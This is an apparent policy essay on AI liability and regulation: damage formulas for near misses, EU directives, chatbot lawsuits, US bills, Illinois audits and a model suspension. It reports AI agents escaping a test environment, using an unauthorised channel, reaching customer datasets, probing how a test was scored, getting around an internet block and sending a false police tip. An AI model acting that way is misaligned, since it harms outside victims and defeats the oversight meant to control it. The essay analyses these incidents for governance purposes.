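- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owners monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
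- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

If M is $10 million, H is $50 million and F is 2, the damages for an accident involving one condition are $120 million. Each further condition doubles the damages, so an accident involving all eight results in $15.4 billion. Because of M, even a nearly harmless incident carries a substantial penalty. According to a comment in a LessWrong discussion of *Foom Liability*, Hanson clarified that someone must still suffer a harm that the responsible party had a duty to avoid.

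Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil finds Hanson's formula fairly arbitrary because it gives every condition equal weight. A jury would also still have to decide whether an AI that was partly improving itself counts as self-improving. But he would welcome a better formula with easily measured inputs, which a legislature could require juries to follow.

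A jump affects the two schemes differently. In Weil's scheme, damages must grow as near misses become rarer, until nobody can pay them. Hanson's scheme keeps damages the same, so the expected penalty falls. For an award of $15.4 billion, the expected penalty is $770 million if a near miss has a 5% chance of occurring, but about $15 million if the chance is 0.1%.

Hanson nevertheless expects near misses even if progress is very uneven, because many things must go wrong together for an AI to destroy humanity. Suppose a disaster requires eight independent failures, each with a 50% chance. A near miss, in which exactly seven occur, is then eight times as likely as a disaster. If a jump in capabilities raises the chance of each failure to 90%, a disaster becomes more likely (43%) than a near miss (38%). Hanson's argument is therefore weaker for systems that are more capable and harder to control.

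Yudkowsky, who is far more worried than Hanson about a sudden takeoff, said he could see the scheme "actually helping" if countries enforced it worldwide.

### Would the incidents of 2026 count?

The attack on Hugging Face had a victim, a developer responsible for it, and harm that OpenAI could easily pay for. It meets some of Hanson's conditions clearly and others only arguably.

| Hanson's condition | Evidence from the Hugging Face attack |
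|---|---|
| Acting as an agent | Yes |
| Wide range of tasks | Probably, since the agents could plan, communicate and hack |
| Intentional deception | Arguable: the agents used an unauthorised channel |
| Negligent monitoring | Arguable: OpenAI lost control for about two and a half days |
| Fighting for control | Arguable: the agents broke out of their test environment |
| Stealing property | Arguable: the agents reached five customer datasets |
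| Improving itself | No clear sign |
| Greatly changed values | No clear sign |

A jury could therefore count from two to six conditions. If the attack cost Hugging Face $50 million, and M and F are unchanged, the damages would be between $240 million and $3.8 billion. This sixteenfold range supports Weil's criticism that the formula leaves a lot of discretion.

Weil's scheme would probably cover the attack too, because better isolation would have protected Hugging Face and would also help contain a more dangerous model. The dispute would be over how much worse the attack could have been. OpenAI could cite METR's finding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, a narrow goal that might never have led to a catastrophe. Weil would excuse a developer that could show it had been confident its system's goals were narrow. OpenAI would have difficulty showing this,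 because it did not expect the agents to escape.

Elasticity is harder to judge for Anthropic's breaches of three organisations during misconfigured tests. Correcting one setting might have prevented the breaches but done little to make the models less willing to attack, so a jury might give these injuries a low weight. Or it might decide that the right precaution was a better system for checking every test, which would also reduce the larger risk.

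Neither scheme would clearly cover the OpenAI agent that got around an internet block on 20 September. It caused little or no known harm outside the company, so there may be nobody who could sue. The LessWrong post *Foom Liability* goes further than Hanson and suggests a penalty of roughly $10 billion for an AI that briefly appears to control several nuclear arsenals but is shut down before it hurts anyone. A government would have to impose this penalty, because it would be a fine rather than punitive damages added to compensation.

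Under current limits, a court could add little to the cost of the July attack. Punitive damages of nine times $50 million would be $450 million, about four days of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. The remedies that LASST and California seek do not depend on how much worse the attack could have been.

Weil told AXRP that courts might accept strict liability for AI but would probably reject his version of punitive damages, as they had long declined to follow Polinsky and Shavell. Legislatures could adopt it, but they almost never make it easier to sue, and many state legislators are afraid to oppose the technology industry. He still advocated all three changes in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) announced his talk and noted that he regularly advises legislators. He hopes to have the proposal ready when lawmakers consider a ban or pause, because making developers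 pay for the risks they create would look moderate by comparison.

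## European directives and American lawsuits: how fast liability law moves

Weil needs legislators to change the law before a catastrophe, and Askell and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they will. One of the conditions in step 4 of their argument is that the law keeps up with the technology. The legal scholar Gary Marchant uses the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of legislatures, regulators and courts to revise their rules more slowly than engineers change the technology those rules cover. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes this problem in Washington, where Democrats who want guardrails on AI will have difficulty getting them because legislation advances in small steps.

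Slow lawmaking matters less if developers have reason to fear existing law. Someone who injures a pedestrian with a new kind of electric scooter can owe damages even if no statute mentions such scooters, because the test for negligence is whether the rider took reasonable care. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer. We therefore need to know both how long legal change takes and how much developers have to fear in the meantime.

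### Europe: one directive withdrawn, one about to apply

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed two directives on liability in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each member state then "transposes" it by passing its own law.

The proposed AI Liability Directive concerned negligence and other fault-based claims. Victims would still have had to prove fault. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under specific conditions, presumed causation. Suppose an AI system wrongly closes a shopkeeper's bank account, and she proves that the developer skipped a test it had a duty to run. She would normally also have to prove that skipping the test caused the error, which is very difficult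 with a neural network. The directive could have let the court presume that link unless the developer disproved it.

The EU's proposed Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive progressed slowly. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* lists a preliminary assessment in June 2021 and dates the proposal to 28 September 2022. *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, from the EESC, an EU advisory body, dates it one day later. The European Parliament published a further impact assessment in September 2024, and on 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal.

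The Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI. American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but the proposal was in trouble before the summit. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that Poland, which then chaired the meetings of EU governments, was interested in continuing work on it. The Commission nevertheless approved the withdrawal on 16 July, according to Council of the EU (2025). EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice appeared on 6 October.

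The EU therefore spent three years on this directive without passing a law. The Commission had noticed AI early, but governments could not agree on what to do about it. Faster procedures would not have resolved that disagreement, so this failure differs from what people usually mean by the pacing problem, which is that lawmakers respond too slowly to new technology.

The other proposal, a revised Product Liability Directive, did become law. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it was signed on 23 October 2024 and entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers had long disputed whether software counted as a product.

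Inside Privacy explains that the new directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and extends that liability to AI and other software. The directive also covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes two changes to how victims prove their case: access to the company's evidence, and presumptions about defects and causation that the company can rebut.

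Suppose a health app tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a drug. The patient has only the bad advice, while the developer has the test results and the records of how it built the system. If the patient's claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, causation or both once the patient shows that they are likely. These rules give people suing over defective products much of the help that the withdrawn directive would have given people who had to prove fault.

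The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves out some of the harms that matter most here. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it, and it does not cover damage to property used only for business. Such victims have to rely on other law, such as contract claims and claims based on fault, which the directive leaves to the member states. The AI Liability Directive would have brought the member states' rules of evidence closer together.

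A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge available when it supplied the product could not have revealed the defect. Member states have some freedom to remove this defence. Where they keep it, a sudden jump in capabilities would strengthen it, since the developer could argue that no existing test would have revealed what its model could do. The defence would be much weaker after several years of gradual warnings.

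National governments have been slow too. In June 2026, six months before the deadline, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania and Croatia among the countries that had published draft bills, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* suggested that many countries were making little progress. Missing the deadline matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A patient in a country that missed it would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

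According to Jones Day, the directive also leaves products already on the market before 9 December 2026 under the old rules, although a substantial modification or update may bring a product under the new ones. A washing machine sold just before that date could stay under the old rules for its entire working life of fifteen years. The transition should be much faster for AI, because developers replace or update their models every few months. By late 2027, most of the models in use will probably be new enough for the directive to apply.

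### Two lawsuits over chatbots

American courts have taken up AI liability without waiting for a statute. The main test so far has been lawsuits by families who blame a chatbot for a child's death.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 she sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google in a federal court in Florida. She claimed the app was a defective product, partly because it did not properly check its users' ages.

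The companies argued that the app was a service rather than a product, and that its output was speech protected by the U.S. Constitution. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. A missing age check, for instance, is part of the design, while an opinion a character voices is closer to expression. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are starting to apply product liability to AI.

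Judge Conway's ruling carries limited weight. She was deciding only whether Garcia's case could continue, so she had to assume that the allegations were true, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

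Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had released the model without adequate safety testing. Like Garcia, they relied on product liability as well as negligence. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. Schonander and MacCarthy wrote in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (June 2026) that defamation and wrongful death cases against AI companies were under way and that one had been settled.

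The companies changed their products much faster than the courts reached decisions:

- In October 2024, as Garcia sued, Character Technologies announced changes for users under 18 and a pop-up message directing users who mention self-harm to a crisis line.
- In December 2024, days after another lawsuit, it announced a separate model for teenagers.
- In September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT.
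- In November 2025, Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

The last change removed the feature at the centre of Garcia's complaint, two months before she settled and without a court order. This is fairly good evidence that a lawsuit can influence a company before a verdict, but it does not prove that fear of damages caused the change. Both cases brought terrible publicity, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had begun asking companies how their chatbots affect children. Senators had also proposed the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors, the day before Character Technologies announced its restriction.

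Congress moved more slowly than Character Technologies. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 30 April 2026. The company's own ban had been in place for five months by then.

Plaintiffs have since tried the same approach on other harms. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued only the developer, not the users. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, lists her claims, which include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance. These are all much older than AI, but Stone considers it unsettled whether or how such standards will apply.

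Part of the difficulty is that chatbots change. A court judging a toaster can examine the design that caused the fire, but a chatbot's developer may have changed it many times since the injury, and a business that built an application on it may have changed it again. Lawyers first have to establish which version caused the harm and who was responsible for it.

### What American legislators have done

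California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against companies that developed, modified or used an AI system. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), these companies may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A delivery firm whose robot knocks down a cyclist, for example, cannot avoid liability by saying that the robot chose its own route. The firm can still argue that the robot did not cause the injury, or that nobody could have foreseen it. AB 316 therefore does not impose strict liability, and a sudden jump in capabilities would strengthen the argument that the harm was unforeseeable.

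AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Congress had yet to pass a federal law on AI. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, who previously oversaw AI policy at the White House, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

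But existing law may not reach the cases that worry people most. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has the same difficulty with intent as the California law in LASST's case. It may also be unclear whether to blame the company that built the model or the business that ran it. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned that an agent might do something criminal by human standards and leave the victim with nobody to sue. Weil supports liability, so the warning is a criticism of the current rules.

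In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays or a failure to take responsibility. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. Such a warning may influence a company that depends on the government's goodwill, but it gives an injured person no new right to sue.

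Two proposals from the same month would change the law itself. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Chris Murphy, a Democratic one, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk describes separate rules for the companies that run agents and the companies that build them:

- An operator would be liable under the hacking law if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
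- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop either of them.

OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face attack, and it was testing how well its agents could hack, so it could hardly have denied knowing that they might be able to. The argument would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is much easier for a plaintiff than proving that OpenAI meant to break into another company. The bill would help plaintiffs less after a sudden jump, when a developer might have had no reason to know that its new model could hack until it did.

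Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would go further than the Hawley-Murphy bill by holding developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, it would let people sue developers over harm from an AI system's conduct if the same conduct would be unlawful for a person. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, notes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. For a victim such as Hugging Face, the fact that somebody's agents broke in would matter far more than the state of mind of OpenAI's staff. State law would remain in force.

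Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced an older and more general product bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, describes the bill as classifying AI systems as products. It would settle nationwide the question that Judge Conway answered provisionally in one case. Stone adds that it would cover businesses that misuse an AI system and let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court.

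None of the three proposals was law at the start of December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed the Hawley-Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act as proposals on 18 November, and Trahan's was a discussion draft. A bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

The bills' prospects depend on votes as well as time. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and up to 290 representatives, so about eleven Republican senators and thirty-one Republican representatives would have to join the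 Democrats. According to *National Law Review*, many of the proposals will probably get no further before the 2028 election unless a major incident changes the politics.

### The law's calendar beside the technology's

Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the lead in frontier AI between February 2024 and June 2026, or about 0.6 a month. The table uses that rate to estimate how many new leading models appeared during each legal step. For the two European directives, the estimates start only in February 2024 and assume the same pace after June 2026. None of the estimates include cases in which a leading company replaced its own model.

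| Legal step | Period | Months | New leading models (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive: proposal to withdrawal | Sept 2022 – Oct 2025 | 36 | 12 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive: proposal to application | Sept 2022 – Dec 2026 | 50 | 20 |
| Garcia: death to lawsuit | Feb – Oct 2024 | 8 | 5 |
| Garcia: lawsuit to ruling on whether the app is a product | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 7 | 4 |
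| Garcia: ruling to settlement | May 2025 – Jan 2026 | 8 | 5 |
| Raine: death to lawsuit | Apr – Aug 2025 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Raine: lawsuit to parental controls | Aug – Sept 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| AB 316: introduction to effect | Jan 2025 – Jan 2026 | 11 | 7 |
| AI LEAD Act: introduction, still not law | Sept 2025 – Dec 2026 | 14 | 8 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act: announcement, still not law | Oct – Dec 2026 | 2 | 1 |
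| CLAIM Act: draft, still not law | Oct – Dec 2026 | 2 | 1 |

Marchant's claim holds up well for legislation. Even California, which moved fastest, took long enough for the lead in AI to change about seven times. The courts were quicker than the EU but still slow compared with the industry. Garcia's case took 22 months from the death to the settlement. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, that length grows about 45-fold over the same period.

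A count of models exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a broad legal standard still applies when a new model comes out. The test in the 1985 directive was whether a product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and the EU used it for almost forty years on products as different as kettles and medical implants. A rule that named a particular testing method for language models might be out of date within a year.

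Early legislation can also do lasting damage. Schonander and MacCarthy give the example of Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, when the commercial internet was just beginning, to shield online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Many people now credit it with the growth of the web, but Schonander and MacCarthy also blame it for letting platforms spread disinformation and harm children. Thirty years later, American courts have started to get around it by treating addictive features as defective products.

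A hasty federal law on AI could similarly take away protection that victims already have. That risk seemed to fall in 2026. A framework that Congresswoman Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte would override some state laws but keep common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to her office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). According to *National Law Review*, the new Congress is much less likely to override state laws on AI.

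### Deterrence before the law is settled

Courts judge past conduct, and they can apply an old standard to a new technology without warning. When Character Technologies designed its app, no court had ruled that a chatbot app could be a product. A court later ruled that one could, and the ruling applied to the company even though the app already existed. A developer that releases a model today therefore has to consider what a court might decide about it in three or five years, including under doctrines that nobody has yet tested on AI.

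At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley predicted that developers would be more careful about how they train their agents if they knew they would be liable for them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. But when the law is unsettled, developers do not know that they will have to pay, so they discount the threat.

Suppose a careless release would do harm H. A court will find the developer liable with probability q, after t years, and the developer discounts future money at a rate of r a year. The expected bill in today's money is

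q·H / (1 + r)^t.

If H is $100 million and the developer is certain to pay at once, its expected liability is $100 million. A five-year wait at a discount rate of 10% reduces the present value to $62 million. If there is also only a 50% chance that the court applies a legal rule favourable to the plaintiff, and then a 50% chance that the plaintiff proves causation, the probability of liability falls to 25% and the present value to $15.5 million. In this example, the legal and factual doubts weaken deterrence more than the delay does. Courts can also make up for delay by adding interest to an award, but they have no similar remedy when a victim loses for lack of proof.

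Legislators can therefore raise the expected bill considerably by making causation easier to prove. If a presumption like the one in the European directive raises the chance of proving causation from 50% to 80%, the expected bill rises from $15.5 million to about $25 million. Cutting the wait from five years to two would raise it only to about $21 million.

Causation is difficult to prove in the chatbot cases because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death, though they recognise exceptions. When an agent breaks into a computer, the chain may be short, but investigators first have to find out whose agent it was, which took months after the May attack on RubyGems.

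Legal uncertainty can make companies more careful. A developer unsure whether a court will consider two weeks of testing reasonable may test for four, because under negligence law a little more care can eliminate its liability entirely. This effect is strongest when extra care has few drawbacks. A developer that might lose its lead with each week of delay is more likely to gamble on the lower standard.

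Legal delay matters far more if capabilities might jump suddenly. Suppose a developer believes it has a 30% chance each year of gaining so large a lead that no court can make it pay. By its estimate, the chance that a judgment in five years will still bind it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Even if it is sure to lose the case, its expected bill for $100 million of harm is only about $17 million before ordinary discounting. This belief weakens the threat of liability even if it is wrong. Character Technologies had no such hopes. It depended on its users, their parents and its investors, and could expect to be in business and within reach of a court when the verdict came.

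### Centrepiece or gap-filler

These difficulties are central to a 2024 debate about how much of AI governance to entrust to tort law. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in the online publication *Lawfare* that tort law has an important but subsidiary role, which is mostly to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil replied that tort law should be the centrepiece, with other policies filling the gaps it leaves.

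Weil starts from the externality, the risk that a developer imposes on other people without paying for it. For climate change he would correct this with a tax, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does a fairly predictable amount of harm, whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he thinks officials cannot easily tell in advance how much danger one training decision adds, but after an accident the harm can often be traced to a particular system and its developer. That favours liability over a tax. The RubyGems attack suggests that tracing may be harder than he expected when agents act covertly.

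Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung had raised the pacing problem, warning that tort doctrine might develop too slowly. Weil agreed that this mattered but denied that it counted against his proposal, because he did not want to rely on judges to change the law. He argued that legislators could announce strict liability and punitive damages in advance, and that developers would respond long before anyone won a case, because "the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards," shapes what companies do.

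The chatbot cases support Weil on the last point, since both companies changed their products before a verdict. The record of legislation does not support him, because his answer to slow courts depends on legislators, who have been slower. In the two years after he wrote, the EU withdrew one liability directive, Congress passed none of the bills described above, and no American legislature adopted his scheme. His opponents have the same problem, because a regulator cannot act until a legislature gives it powers. The comparison therefore depends on which kind of law is easier to pass and lasts longer. A liability statute can be short and general, which helps it last, but Weil acknowledges that legislators rarely make it easier to sue.

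His opponents also worried that some developers would go ahead regardless of the legal penalties because they underestimated the danger. Weil answers with his insurance requirement, which would give a more cautious insurer a say and make an optimistic developer start paying for the risk immediately. He admits that this makes his proposal something of a hybrid, since requiring insurance before deployment acts before any harm occurs. The requirement therefore brings his position closer to his opponents'.

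Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung disagreed more sharply with Weil about innovation. They feared that strict liability would discourage useful work, since AI brings benefits to society that developers cannot charge for. Weil replied that governments can reward those benefits directly with grants, tax credits and prizes, and that excusing developers from paying for accidents is a clumsy subsidy because it is worth most to the developers who cause the most harm.

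Weil also argues that strict liability encourages research that neither negligence law nor regulation would. Suppose a developer already takes every precaution that experts recognise, and a $50 million research project might find a new one that would prevent $80 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so it has no financial reason to fund the project. Under strict liability, it would save $80 million by spending $50 million. A regulator can require established precautions but cannot easily order a company to discover new ones. Weil notes that his opponents accept this advantage, which matters a great deal if he is right that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe.

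The same belief explains why he rejects the Price-Anderson Act, which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung had suggested as a possible model. He argues that engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, so the government can cap operators' liability and rely on safety rules to prevent accidents. Regulators have no equivalent rules to write for AI, short of banning models above a certain level of capability. A cap would therefore remove the developer's incentive to prevent accidents without replacing it with anything reliable.

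This argument is not enough to support Weil's conclusion. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, the threat of large damages can only lead the developer to do more research, wait or abandon the system. A regulator could also order the developer to wait, and that order would bind even a company that hopes soon to be beyond the reach of any court.

Weil does accept direct regulation in some areas. He would consider it for models whose developers publish the weights, because tort law cannot reach some of the harm that may follow. He also doubts that AI companies can defend themselves against hackers working for a foreign government, however much they would owe if a stolen model hurt someone. He therefore suggests security rules and direct support from the government's cyber defenders for the most capable models.

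## Audits and powers to block a release: rules that act before harm

If progress is discontinuous, Askell and colleagues favour measures that act before harm occurs, such as an order to wait. When they wrote in 2019, they had no such rules for frontier AI to examine. By the end of 2026, Illinois had passed a law requiring audits, the European Commission had gained power over the largest models, and the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

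### When regulation beats liability

Shavell set out the standard comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability usually has two advantages. A company tends to know more than an official about how dangerous its work is and what it would cost to make it safer, and liability lets the company decide which precautions to take. Lawsuits also cost money only after someone has been hurt, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. Regulation does better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when its victims might never sue, because the company must still follow safety rules in both cases.

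Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million per developer and would prevent $10 million of expected harm at one developer and $90 million at another. An official who cannot tell them apart knows only the average, $50 million, so she requires both to buy it. Together they spend $60 million to prevent $100 million of harm, a net gain of $40 million. Under liability, only the more dangerous developer buys the safeguard, and the net gain is $60 million. But this works only if that developer expects to pay for at least a third of the harm it causes. If it expects to pay for only 30%, because it might go bankrupt or escape detection, the safeguard would save it $27 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Neither developer then buys it under liability, so the official's crude rule is better.

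In a companion article, Shavell showed that regulation and liability often work best together. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would need without liability, and liability gives the most dangerous companies a reason to do more.

Most of these considerations favour regulation over liability for catastrophic AI accidents. No developer could pay for a trillion-dollar accident, and investigators needed months to trace the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents. Regulation should also be fairly cheap to run, because so few companies build frontier models. The main argument for liability is that developers know more about their models than regulators do, since they train them and run most of the tests.

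### Illinois: an audit every year

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require independent audits. The law takes effect in January 2027. The audits begin in 2028 and apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. The firm expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because accountants know little about AI safety and few AI safety researchers have conducted a formal audit.

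The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, not whether its models are safe. The developer must write and publish its own safety framework, which defines dangerous capabilities and describes its precautions. Because the state can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, a cautious lawyer might advise them to promise little.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer's framework to address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

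The revenue threshold would let a company escape the audit and the quarterly summaries if it trained a frontier model, used it only for its own research and earned nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced a similar plan in 2024, when it said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. However, Askell and colleagues' argument is mainly about developers that no longer need customers.

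An annual audit is also slow, because at the rate Epoch AI has measured, the lead in frontier AI would change about seven times between audits. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The attack on Hugging Face would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many near misses would go unreported, including some that Weil would want courts to punish.

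The Act does not let Illinois halt a model for being dangerous. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $3 million in about 40 minutes. The published audit may matter more than the fine, because customers, insurers and plaintiffs can use it. The Act creates no new right to sue but leaves existing remedies in place. It also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, if Congress passes one.

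### Anthropic's draft and its competitors

Illinois has no power to halt a model, but Anthropic's draft federal bill would create that power. The company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

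The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. In a June essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed compulsory testing for a fourth danger, automated research that could speed up the other three. The draft does not include this danger among its grounds for a halt, although it is the main danger of internal use.

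AFP reports that the government could block a model's "release or use" under the draft, but it is unclear whether that includes the developer's own internal use. The draft's size test suits the problem better than Illinois's because, under the framework behind the draft, a company that trains very large models would qualify by spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if it sold nothing.

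The requirement of imminent danger could seriously hinder worthwhile suspensions. Suppose a suspension costs a developer and its customers $50 million a day and lasts 19 days, or $950 million in total. If the suspected fault could cause $1 billion of harm, the suspension is worthwhile only if the harm is at least 95% likely. If it could cause $1 trillion of harm, a likelihood of about 0.1% is enough. A good rule would therefore require less proof as the possible harm grows, but a judge might well decide that a 0.1% risk is not imminent.

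The 72-hour deadline is also longer than the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about 60 hours, so an evaluator who noticed the attack at the start could have met the deadline after the attack was over.

Two other federal proposals would let the government act without first persuading a judge. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026 (Crowell & Moring). *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the other, a draft that Republican and Democratic senators were negotiating in September.

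| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Internal use | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Unclear | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Covered | Reworked version would override only weaker state laws |
| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Unclear | Overrides state AI laws |

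Under Anthropic's draft, a model could presumably stay in use until the judge ruled, whereas an emergency order would stop it while the company appealed. The draft therefore protects developers better from a mistaken or vindictive official, but protects the public less from a fast-moving danger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. If Anthropic's draft became law, it could also replace Illinois's audits before the first one took place.

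### The June suspension

Anthropic had its own reasons to want a judge involved. On 12 June 2026, three days after it released Fable 5, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers.

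The department can use this type of letter to require one company, privately and with immediate effect, to get a licence before exporting something. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had ever used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The letter, which Bloomberg published four days later, relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

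Both were an awkward fit. The rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export only if the company "releases" it to that person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code, and that the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on enough of those answers. One company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little reason to rule.

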